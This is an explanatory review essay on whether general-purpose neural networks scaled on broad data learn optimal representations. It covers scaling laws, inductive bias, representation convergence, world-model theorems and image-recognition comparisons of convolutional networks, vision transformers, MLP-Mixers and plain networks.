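# Do general-purpose neural networks, scaled on broad tasks, learn optimal representations?

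## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. For decades engineers designed a different network for each kind of data, such as photographs or molecules, and built facts about the subject into the design. Many researchers now think most of this tailoring is unnecessary.

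Proponents claim that a network with little built-in knowledge of its subject will learn useful representations by itself if it is large enough and trains on varied enough data. They also claim that, with enough scale, these representations match or beat anything specialists could have built in by hand.

Those sentences run together four claims that can be true or false separately:

- A general-purpose architecture catches up with specialised ones in accuracy.
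- A general-purpose architecture overtakes specialised ones.
- Different models, trained separately, come to share a representation.
- The shared representation captures what generated the data, for instance the law behind a planet's motion, and does more than help to predict the next observation.

People often cite evidence for one of these in support of another. A network can match another model's accuracy without ever exceeding it. Two networks can share a representation because both learned the same shortcut, a solution that predicts the training data well but fails when conditions change. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) distinguishes eight senses in which a general model might "replace" a specialised one and points out that equal accuracy does not imply equal robustness.

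### One photograph, two networks

A colour photograph of a dog, 224 pixels on each side, enters a neural network as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the output of the layer before it. Such a list, a vector of internal activations, is a representation of the photograph. In a useful representation, the vectors for pictures of dogs lie close together, and a simple calculation can tell them from those for cats.

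The architecture is the fixed plan of the layers. It determines which numbers feed into which and where the network reuses the same weights. A convolutional network slides a small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, across the picture. This design builds in the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that an ear looks the same wherever it appears. It also gives the network a form of equivariance, meaning that when a dog moves left in the picture, the pattern of activations moves left too.

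A transformer has much weaker assumptions built in. It cuts the picture into patches, and from the first layer on, an operation called attention lets every patch draw information from every other patch, in proportions that depend on the content. If the patches were shuffled, attention by itself would produce the same results in the shuffled order. Learned position markers distinguish one place from another, but the transformer still has to learn from examples that neighbouring patches are usually more closely related than distant ones.

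The two networks differ in inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. The transformer's bias is weak in that nobody tailored it to images, but it still has some, since cutting a picture into patches groups nearby pixels. Every learning method needs some bias, because many functions fit any finite set of examples and something has to select among them. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which rules out a completely general learning algorithm.

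Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For the dog photograph, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right label, which is 0.69 if "dog" gets a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 if it gets 0.9. Engineers often start by minimising a loss on a large general collection of examples, which is called pretraining. They then reuse the network for another task, such as classifying X-rays from a few hundred labelled examples. Success on the new task is called transfer. According to the view under examination, pretraining works best when the task is broad, meaning that its examples demand many different skills or facts. Transfer also assumes that the new task has some structure in common with the earlier ones. Goyal and Bengio describe a learner that has practised tasks A, B and C and now faces D. Without shared structure, there is almost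 no reason to expect it to succeed.

A representation is optimal for a set of tasks, in the loose sense, if it keeps all the information they need. Raw pixels already meet this standard for image tasks. The strict sense also requires that the representation keep nothing else. In a photo of a dog on grass, the grass is irrelevant to naming the animal but helps in guessing where the photo was taken. A representation can therefore be optimal only relative to particular tasks and a data distribution, meaning the range of inputs and how often each occurs.

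Built-in structure and training data can partly replace each other. For example, an engineer can help a network recognize objects regardless of position by building this into the network or by adding shifted copies of every photograph to the training set. Goyal and Bengio adopt the description of inductive biases as "training data in disguise". Researchers can measure how much data a given bias replaces, and whether that amount holds up as datasets grow.

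### The scaling law

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of their data. In all four domains the error fell along a curve of the same form:

L(R) = L∞ + A · R^(−b)

Here L is the loss and R is the resource, which can be training examples, parameters (the weights) or compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large R gets. A is a constant, and b is the scaling exponent, which determines how fast the rest of the loss falls as R grows. Hestness and colleagues usually found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35.

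With exponents that small, lowering the loss much takes very large increases in compute. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern applied the formula 2.57 × C^(−0.048), where C is compute, to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. By that formula, a thousand times more compute lowers the loss by 28 per cent, from 1.73 to 1.24. With the same exponent, a design that lowers the constant A (here 2.57) by a tenth reduces the loss about as much as a ninefold increase in compute.

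For two architectures with no irreducible loss, the ratio of their losses is

L₂ / L₁ = (A₂ / A₁) · C^(b₁ − b₂)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the ratio is the same at every scale. If they differ, the ratio keeps changing as C grows. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two cases are:

| Compute | Specialised network (A = 1, b = 0.05) | General network, same exponent (A = 2, b = 0.05) | General network, larger exponent (A = 2, b = 0.10) |
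|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| about a million units | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| about a trillion units | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |

With the same exponent, the general network always has twice the specialised network's loss and needs about a million times the compute to match it. Yet the absolute difference shrinks from 1.00 to 0.25, and may become too small to notice on a test where answers are scored only as right or wrong. The general network can therefore catch up on a benchmark while its loss remains twice as high. With a larger exponent, the general network matches the specialised one at a million units and then leads by a widening margin. It can also overtake if the specialised network's built-in assumption is partly false, because the specialised network may then have a higher L∞.

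Hestness and colleagues found that better architectures improved the constant but did not change the exponent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence in language models of both this pattern and a change in the exponent. The LSTM, an older design that reads text strictly in order, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5, which suggests that the two have different exponents. When they removed several later refinements of the transformer, the exponent barely changed. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better tuning might help the LSTM.

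Designs with more built-in structure can have better scaling exponents. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports that, for molecules, models with more built-in symmetry have better exponents. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures and found that the best one can change with scale, as would happen if some of their scaling curves crossed.

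The scaling exponent may depend on the data as much as on the model's design. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021), switching datasets strongly changed the exponent. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) hypothesize instead that general features of today's language models fix the exponents, while data and architectural details affect only the constants. They suggest that the exponent may depend on the data early in training and settle later.

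### Where the claim comes from

The best-known source is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes from each case that built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning on far more computation. He wants researchers to stop building in even "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries".

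That is a historical argument about which methods win. It is relevant to catching up and overtaking, but not to whether learned representations agree with one another or capture what generated the data. Sutton's computer vision example also supports the argument less clearly than his others, because the winning networks of 2019 still had convolution built in.

The same idea circulated inside the laboratories. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview (*Dario Amodei*, 2026) that he had written a document in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it he listed seven things that matter, including compute, the quantity of data and a broad distribution of data, and gave little weight to clever new techniques.

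Gwern gave the idea its usual name, the scaling hypothesis, after the release of GPT-3. The strong version is that once researchers have an architecture that scales and can be applied fairly uniformly, larger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The weak version, which *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributes to DeepMind, is that researchers must still invent the right components one by one, but can then scale up each one. Gwern lists convolutions as well as attention as examples of scalable architectures, so even the strong version allows a network to have built-in assumptions about space.

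The most extreme version of the claim attributes everything to the data. In *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, Betker (2023) reports that sufficiently large models trained long enough on the same dataset converge to the same point, whatever their architecture. This is an undeveloped form of the claim that models learn a shared representation, although Betker compared models' outputs, not their internal activations.

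### The case for built-in structure

Goyal and Bengio start from the usual test of a network, which uses held-back examples from the same source as the training data. A good score on that test is weak evidence of how the network will perform on data from elsewhere. Predicting its performance on data that may differ from the training data requires an assumption about how the two are related, and that assumption is itself an inductive bias.

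More data of the same kind does not always remove the difficulty. If no photograph shows a dog on the Moon, a training set drawn from existing photographs will never contain that scene, however large it is. A person who knows what dogs and the Moon look like can still picture it. Goyal and Bengio call this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts systematic generalisation, and they think people have it because human thought is biased towards reusable parts.

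They also distinguish knowledge that holds whatever else changes in the world, such as the equation E = mc², from rules that may fit the existing records perfectly but fail when circumstances change, such as a rule that one country's national income grows by five per cent a year. To get networks to learn the first kind, they would build in a preference for variables that act as causes and effects, an expectation that a change in the world affects few of these variables at once, and a division of knowledge into pieces that the network can recombine. They call bigger datasets and more computing power "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases".

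They concede that imperfect biases do the most harm on large datasets, and that even a good bias may help less there. They therefore recommend tests in which the learner sees only a few examples of something new. They also concede that they had no finished design combining their proposals. Their list of useful biases includes attention and pretraining, so part of their disagreement with Sutton is about which assumptions count as general.

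Advocates of scale answer that broad data leave less of the world outside the training distribution. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, generalised poorly to other writing, and that models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide sample of the web. GPT-2 was also larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of broader data.

Sutton does not support the claim. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," referring to the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at simple sums to solving Olympiad mathematics. Sutton replied that if only one solution gets all the problems right, finding it does not count as generalisation. Whether or not it counts, advocates of scale are hoping for a task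 so varied that only the right solution fits it.

Rezaee offers more recent support for Goyal and Bengio, finding that researchers who put proteins, molecules or tables into language models kept adding the missing structure back through extra modules or special tokens. But the finding concerns data recast as language, which is a harder test for a general model than training directly on the original data, and only one person screened the papers. Rezaee also describes TabPFN, a network for tables whose useful bias comes mainly from pretraining on a huge range of synthetic tasks rather than from a design made for one subject.

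The first cases compare the accuracy of general and specialised networks on the same test. The next cases examine what representations contain, using problems with a known right answer, such as planetary orbits and arithmetic. The last cases examine how similar representations are across models and how much they depend on the training data.

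## Why scale and varied tasks might produce good representations

Information theory gives exact definitions for the loose and strict senses of "optimal". Let X be the input, Y the correct answers to all the tasks, and Z the representation that the network computes from X. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. A representation is sufficient if

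I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y)

Someone who sees only Z can then predict the answers as well as someone who sees the whole input X, but no better, because everything in Z comes from X. A sufficient representation is minimal if no other sufficient representation keeps less information about the input, measured by I(X; Z). An optimal representation in the strict sense is both sufficient and minimal.

These definitions don't account for how easy the information is to use. If a network scrambled its vectors in a complicated but reversible way, they would be as sufficient and minimal as before, but a simple calculation might no longer be enough to distinguish dogs from cats. To be useful in practice, a representation must also arrange information so that it is easy to extract.

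### Eight pictures

For example, a set of eight pictures might show a black dog, a white dog, a black hen and a white hen, each once on grass and once on sand. The four animals are the states that matter, and the background is an irrelevant variant. If a representation only sorts the pictures into groups and gives each group one vector, there are 4,140 ways to group them, from a single group of eight to eight groups of one.

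A network trained to tell dogs from hens can use any grouping of the pictures that never puts a dog with a hen. There are 15 ways to group the four dog pictures and 15 ways to group the four hen pictures, so 15 × 15 = 225 groupings are adequate. If the network must also tell black animals from white ones, each group can contain only animals of the same species and color. There are two pictures of each of the four combinations, and the network can either group each pair together or separate it, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 adequate groupings.

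All 16 groupings solve both tasks perfectly and differ only in how much they record about the background, so labelled examples give no reason to prefer one over another. Only a preference for simplicity selects the minimal grouping, which ignores the background altogether.

| Tasks | Adequate groupings | Simplest adequate grouping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,140 | 1 group (0 bits) |
| Dog or hen | 225 | 2 groups (1 bit) |
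| Dog or hen; black or white | 16 | 4 groups (2 bits) |
| Dog or hen; black or white; grass or sand | 1 | 8 groups (3 bits) |

A preference for simplicity can do harm when there are too few tasks. The simplest grouping for the dog-or-hen task discards colour, so it is useless for telling black from white. But once the background matters too, the network has to distinguish all eight pictures, and the strict definition no longer favours any compression. A model that must be able to answer every possible question has to keep all the information, and can improve only how that information is arranged.

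A network can also learn a shortcut from its training data. If the training set contains only dogs on grass and hens on sand, grouping the pictures by background gets every one right and is exactly as simple as grouping them by animal. Training a larger network on more pictures of the same kind would not correct this, because the shortcut would still get every picture right.

### Why memorising should lose

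Training changes a network step by step, and some adequate solutions are easier to reach than others. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern describes a large network as a vast collection of sub-models. Those that memorise parts of the data or rely on superficial features learn fastest, so they will dominate after a short training run on a small dataset.

Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition. That is enough to cover all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. But there are a trillion pairs of numbers below a million, while the method of adding digits and carrying stays the same length. As the examples increase, a sub-model that memorises them has to become enormous or make mistakes. After enough examples, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums is one that adds.

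Gwern extends this to all of language in an argument known as the pretraining thesis. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings it to between 3 and 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People predicting the same kind of text need about 0.7 bits. The remaining improvements are tiny on average, since even perfect use of "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character. But they depend on harder things, such as remembering who has died in a story or knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt. Gwern argues that a model can reach the human level only by understanding what the text describes.

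The argument holds only if the data grows along with the network and the training process responds to very small gains. On a fixed dataset, a larger network has more room for a lookup table, so size alone could help the memorising sub-model. Gwern lists several other ways the argument could fail: there might not be enough text in the world, the architecture might stop improving, or the model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Gwern took GPT-3's performance as evidence that these obstacles were not decisive. But performance is only evidence about behaviour. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out whether it has learned a rule or a very large set of special cases, as they have done with arithmetic and other small tasks.

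### Capacity, tasks and simplicity

Gwern's account explains why a single model might learn something general. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, go further and argue that different models should end up with the same representation, one that reflects the reality behind the data. They also measured how similar vision and language models are, but their explanation starts from the standard formula for training:

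f* = the function f in F with the smallest (average loss on the dataset + R(f))

F is the set of functions the network can compute, and R is a penalty for complicated solutions. Huh and colleagues identify three pressures: a larger F, a more demanding dataset and loss, and a preference for simple solutions, which may come from R or from the network itself.

A larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution. In the picture example, none of the 1,094 groupings available to a network limited to three groups solves both the animal and the colour task. Two such networks might fail in different ways, while two larger ones could both solve the tasks. Huh and colleagues propose that bigger models are therefore more likely to converge to a shared representation, which they call the capacity hypothesis. It assumes that one best representation exists and that training can find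 it. When 16 representations are equally good, greater capacity alone does not lead two networks to learn the same one.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, doubt that making an ordinary network larger enables it to compute the right function. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces, which can approximate a curve closely but never match it exactly. They trained networks with twelve of these units on points from the curve y = x². As the number of points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly improved their placement.

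Beyond the last training point, such a network continues in a straight line. If it fitted the curve perfectly up to x = 4 and then continued at the same slope, it would give 64 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Rocha and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot correct this error, and that built-in symmetries and similar remedies work only because a person supplied the correct structure. Within the training range, though, the errors may be too small to notice, and a network can answer "dog" correctly without computing anything exactly. Their objection therefore counts mainly against the claim that representations capture what generated the data, and much less against claims about accuracy.

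Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, which is the pressure from tasks shown in the table. Huh and colleagues point out that some common training methods already contain many tasks, since predicting the next word can require grammar in one sentence and geography in another. Gwern mentions a similar effect in video games. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level separately and got worse at others, but agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

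The number of tasks matters less than what they require. Suppose the network that already handles animals and colours must also separate black dogs and white hens from white dogs and black hens. All 16 groupings already solve this task, so it eliminates none of them. More generally, *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) states that representations can converge if the tasks together span the space of the underlying data.

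*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* disputes Huh and colleagues' worry that energy limits might push specialised systems away from the shared representation. It suggests that such limits could help instead, by discouraging needless activity in the network.

The rest of the argument relies on a bias towards simplicity. Huh and colleagues propose that deep networks favour simple solutions even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and that larger networks do so more strongly. This helps only if what is simple for the network is also simple in the world. *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks* (Huh, 2024) describes a case where the two differ. Huh trained networks of different depths to reproduce linear functions, which are among the easiest functions to write down. The functions varied in rank, the number of independent combinations of the inputs that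 they use. Shallow networks learned all of them perfectly, while deeper ones did worse as the rank rose. The effect persisted across a wide range of training settings, though a better training method might still remove it.

### No free lunch, and how much it matters

In 1996 David Wolpert proved a version of the "no free lunch" theorem in which every learner averages 50 per cent accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems. For example, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight pictures yes or no. Once a learner has seen seven of the labels, two of the 256 remain possible, one with "yes" for the last picture and one with "no". If all labellings are equally likely, any method of guessing the last label has a 50 per cent chance of being right.

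Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real problems are nothing like a random draw from all possible ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be compressed into a program even 20 bits shorter than itself, whereas real datasets compress well. A learner that prefers simple solutions can therefore do well on many subjects, and they conclude that in debates about built-in structure "the no free lunch theorems should play no part".

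They tested this by turning tables, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel for each column, and training a small convolutional network on them. The network still performed well, even though its built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related was false for these images. They also found that the probability GPT-3 gives to a number sequence falls exponentially with the length of the formula needed to produce it, and that larger versions of GPT-3 favour simple sequences more. Even an untrained GPT-2 network with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

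In this reply, learning still needs a bias, but one bias can suit many subjects. However, a model can beat chance on airline delays and still do much worse than the best specialised method. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. A specialised architecture is like a language in which solutions to one kind of problem are short, which can be a large advantage when data are scarce. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it cannot implement some short programs that would generalise well. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation, but its finite context still limits how much.

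### The same predictions from different internals

Training loss measures a network's outputs, and many different internal representations can produce the same outputs. If one layer multiplies its vectors by an invertible matrix and the next layer multiplies by the inverse, the output stays the same. Preferring simplicity doesn't single out one representation either, since a rotated set of vectors is no more complicated than the original. Even perfect loss therefore doesn't by itself show that two networks share a representation.

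For one layer, though, there is a proof that the possible differences are limited. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that compute the probability of an answer y to an input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the representation just before the output, g(y) is a learned vector for the answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Many classifiers and language models have this form, including GPT-2 and GPT-3. Suppose two such models, with functions f₁, g₁ and f₂, g₂, always give the same probabilities. Take two answers, a and b, and compare the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities in each model. The sums cancel, leaving

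(g₁(a) − g₁(b)) · f₁(x) = (g₂(a) − g₂(b)) · f₂(x)

If each representation consists of M numbers, M suitable pairs of answers give M such equations. Solving them gives f₁(x) = A f₂(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input, so the two representations are the same up to a linear transformation.

The proof requires the differences between answer vectors to point in M independent directions, where M is how many numbers the last representation contains. This takes at least M + 1 possible answers. A network that only separates dogs from hens has two answers, so it can meet this condition only if its last representation is a single number. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in its last representation and about 50,000 possible next tokens, far more than the 769 required.

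Two models would agree exactly only with unlimited data and perfect training, so Roeder and colleagues also tested models trained in practice. In small image models, the linear similarity between separately trained networks rose with the amount of data and with the number of units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers resembled one another much more than earlier layers did. We would expect this from the proof, although the proof does not strictly cover models whose representations differ in size.

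A linear transformation can still change which items are nearest to each other. If three items lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the item nearest to the first is the one at (1, 0). After the horizontal direction is stretched threefold, the nearest is the one at (0, 2). Huh and colleagues compare models by checking whether the same items are neighbours in each, so two networks can satisfy the theorem and still score poorly on their measure. The theorem also applies to two networks that have learned the same shortcut.

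Huh and colleagues derive a stronger form of agreement in an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of the vectors for two observations, a and b, approaches a constant plus

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Now suppose that pictures and text are both one-to-one records of the same events. The probabilities are then the same for both, and a picture network and a text network will arrive at the same inner products, and so at the same distances.

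The one-to-one condition is hard to meet, because the caption "a dog" fits millions of photographs, and no photograph shows everything that a paragraph about freedom of speech conveys. Even if the condition holds, the networks share a record of which things occur together, which may fall well short of the laws that explain why. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), there is still no consensus about what representations are converging to.

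### What a competent agent must have learned

Other theorems show what a system must have learned, given what it can do. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study agents, which are systems that choose actions. They prove that an agent that still does nearly as well as possible when its surroundings change in many different ways must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates its data. If the agent does as well as possible, the model is exact.

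Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and the effects of actions follow fixed probabilities. The agent can pursue goals with up to n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. By asking the agent to pursue suitable goals and watching what it does, an observer can then estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

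√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a door handle that a robot uses works with some unknown probability. An observer gives the robot two buttons. Pressing the first succeeds if the handle works at most 30 times in the next 100 tries, and pressing the second succeeds if it works more than 30 times. A competent robot presses the button with the better odds. The observer repeats the offer with different thresholds and estimates how often the handle works from the threshold at which the robot switches buttons.

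With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 101 and at most 0.0075 when n = 10,001. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about rare events. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to know any of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about them from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

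They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, and shows that competence on a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that act partly at random, the failure rate δ must be below one half. A robot that chose its button by tossing a coin would succeed half the time whatever the threshold, so it would always do at least half as well as the best robot, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

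None of this proves that training a larger network will produce such an agent. The theorems show what follows about an agent's knowledge if it is competent over a huge range of goals, which is a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) calls universal competence "generically unattainable" in a world much larger than the agent, and offers guarantees only for the parts of the environment where the agent has demonstrated its ability.

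Richens and colleagues also recover the model from the agent's choices, not from its internal activations. They say explicitly that they have shown the information is there, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A probe might find the information conveniently laid out, or scattered across the network in a form that is hard to use.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a switch and a lamp in a room always change together. To pursue goals in that room, an agent needs to know only how often each combination of switch and lamp states follows each action. If someone might disconnect the lamp, the agent also needs to know that the switch controls the lamp and not the other way round.

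## Image recognition with convolutions, transformers and plain networks

Image recognition is a good first test because researchers have removed the convolutional network's assumptions about images one at a time and measured the effect. Most comparisons use ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Accuracy is the percentage of photographs held out of training for which the network's top-ranked category is correct.

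### From most built-in structure to least

A convolutional layer is a plain layer with restrictions on its weights. In a plain layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and each connection has its own weight. *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023) gives the example of a picture two pixels high and three wide, with a filter two pixels square. The filter fits in two places, so the layer has six inputs and two outputs, and a plain layer would need 12 weights. The convolution sets four of them to zero, because those pixels lie outside the filter. The other eight share four values, because the filter is the same in both places. The zeros correspond to the convolutional network's assumption about nearby pixels, and the shared values to its assumption about position. Most convolutional networks also shrink the picture from layer to layer, so that later layers deal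 with larger regions.

The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), drops much of the image-specific structure built into convolutional networks. It cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies the pixel values in each patch by the same learned matrix. Besides cutting the image into patches, its designers use the two-dimensional layout only when they adapt a trained network to larger pictures and stretch its position markers to fit.

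*MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) kept the patches but replaced attention with two small plain networks. One processes each patch separately, using the same weights for every patch, and the other combines information across patches. The second network's weights depend on the patches' positions and, unlike the proportions in attention, are the same for every photograph.

*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer that treats every pixel, rather than every patch, as a separate item. Its position markers start as random numbers, so nothing in the design indicates which pixels are neighbours. It still applies the same weights to every pixel, which a plain network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), does not.

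| Network | Later layers cover larger regions | Same weights at every position | Groups nearby pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | In every layer |
| Vision transformer | No | Yes | Only within patches |
| MLP-Mixer | No | For processing patches, not for combining them | Only within patches |
| Pixel transformer | No | Yes | No |
| Plain network | No | No | No |

One way to test these assumptions is to rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same way before training. This destroys no information, and it makes no difference to a plain network, whose design treats all pixel orders alike. When Tolstikhin and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by about 45 per cent for a Mixer and 75 per cent for a ResNet, a standard convolutional network.

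When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the pixels in a vision transformer's input images, its accuracy fell from 82.8 to 57.6 per cent. Yet their pixel transformer works well with no built-in assumption about which pixels are neighbours. They suggest that shuffling does more harm than removing that assumption because it also undermines weight sharing, as the same matrix is then applied to a different jumble of pixels in each patch. Sharing weights across positions may therefore matter more than grouping nearby pixels.

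Transformers learn from data some of the spatial structure that is built into convolutions. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' trained networks, patches that were close together, or in the same row or column, had similar position markers. Parts of the first layers drew information only from nearby patches, much as a convolution does. Hand-designed two-dimensional markers worked no better than learned ones.

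### More data reverses the ranking

Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained vision transformers on three datasets of increasing size: ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (14 million photographs) and JFT-300M (a private Google collection of 303 million). They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet (continued its training there) and tested it. A model with 307 million weights reached 76.5 per cent accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet, 85.2 per cent after ImageNet-21k and 87.1 per cent after JFT-300M.

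When pretrained on ImageNet alone, ResNets did better than transformers, and a large transformer did worse than one with 86 million weights. With 303 million photographs, the ranking reversed. The largest transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy, against 87.54 for the largest ResNet, and needed about a quarter of the pretraining time on the same kind of chip. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, had already reached 88.5 per cent, but used about five times as much computing time as the largest transformer.

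Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M to find the dataset size at which the ranking changes. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet using similar compute when both were trained on 9 million photographs, but better when they were trained on 90 million. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

They also varied the compute while keeping all 303 million photographs. Averaged over five test sets, transformers needed between a quarter and a half as much compute as ResNets for the same accuracy. The ImageNet results in the table below are less one-sided. Compute is in billions of billions of operations, and the corrected labels are a later set under which any of several objects in a photograph can count as a correct answer.

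| Compute (ResNet / transformer) | ResNet, original labels | Transformer, original labels | ResNet, corrected labels | Transformer, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 55 | 77.5 | 80.7 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| 199 / 196 | 82.1 | 84.4 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| 563 / 783 | 85.0 | 86.3 | 89.7 | 89.4 |
| 3,306 / 4,262 | 87.2 | 88.1 | 90.2 | 90.4 |

On the original labels, the transformer's lead shrinks with scale from 3.2 points to 0.9, even though the two larger transformers used about a third more compute than the ResNets they are compared with. On the corrected labels, the lead almost disappears. A larger scaling exponent would make the lead widen, and these results show no sign of that, although accuracies this close to their ceiling are a poor way to detect it.

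The Mixer also came closer to the vision transformer when both were pretrained on more data. With ImageNet alone, it scored 76.4 per cent, against 79.7 for a comparable vision transformer. After pretraining on JFT-300M, the largest Mixer scored 87.9 per cent and the largest vision transformer 88.6. When Tolstikhin and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and increased the number of photographs, the Mixer improved faster than the transformer, while the ResNet levelled off. But they also listed a newer convolutional network, NFNet, which scored 89.2 per cent after pretraining on JFT-300M and took less time to pretrain than the largest vision transformer.

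### Doing without patches or shared weights

Bachmann and colleagues asked how far data can make up for a network's lack of built-in knowledge of images. They first trained plain networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten categories. The best reached 75 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 for a small ResNet. After pretraining on 12 million photographs from ImageNet-21k, a plain network reached 94 per cent on CIFAR-10, but only 43 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 70 for the ResNet.

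Bachmann and colleagues narrowed the gap on ImageNet to 18 points by averaging the plain network's predictions over 100 crops of each test photograph. They suspect that the network is worse at recognizing off-center objects, which convolutions handle by design.

More data can therefore make up for a lack of built-in structure, at least on the easier test. But the comparison favors the plain network because the ResNet had no pretraining. The plain network also needs an especially large share of its compute for data. For compute C, the best number of examples grew roughly as C^0.65 and the best number of weights as C^0.35. With ten times the compute, the plain network should get about 4.5 times as many examples and 2.2 times as many weights, whereas the usual advice for transformers trained on text is to multiply both by about 3.2. Bachmann and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single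 graphics card, so their results don't show whether plain networks would catch up on ImageNet with hundreds of millions of photographs.

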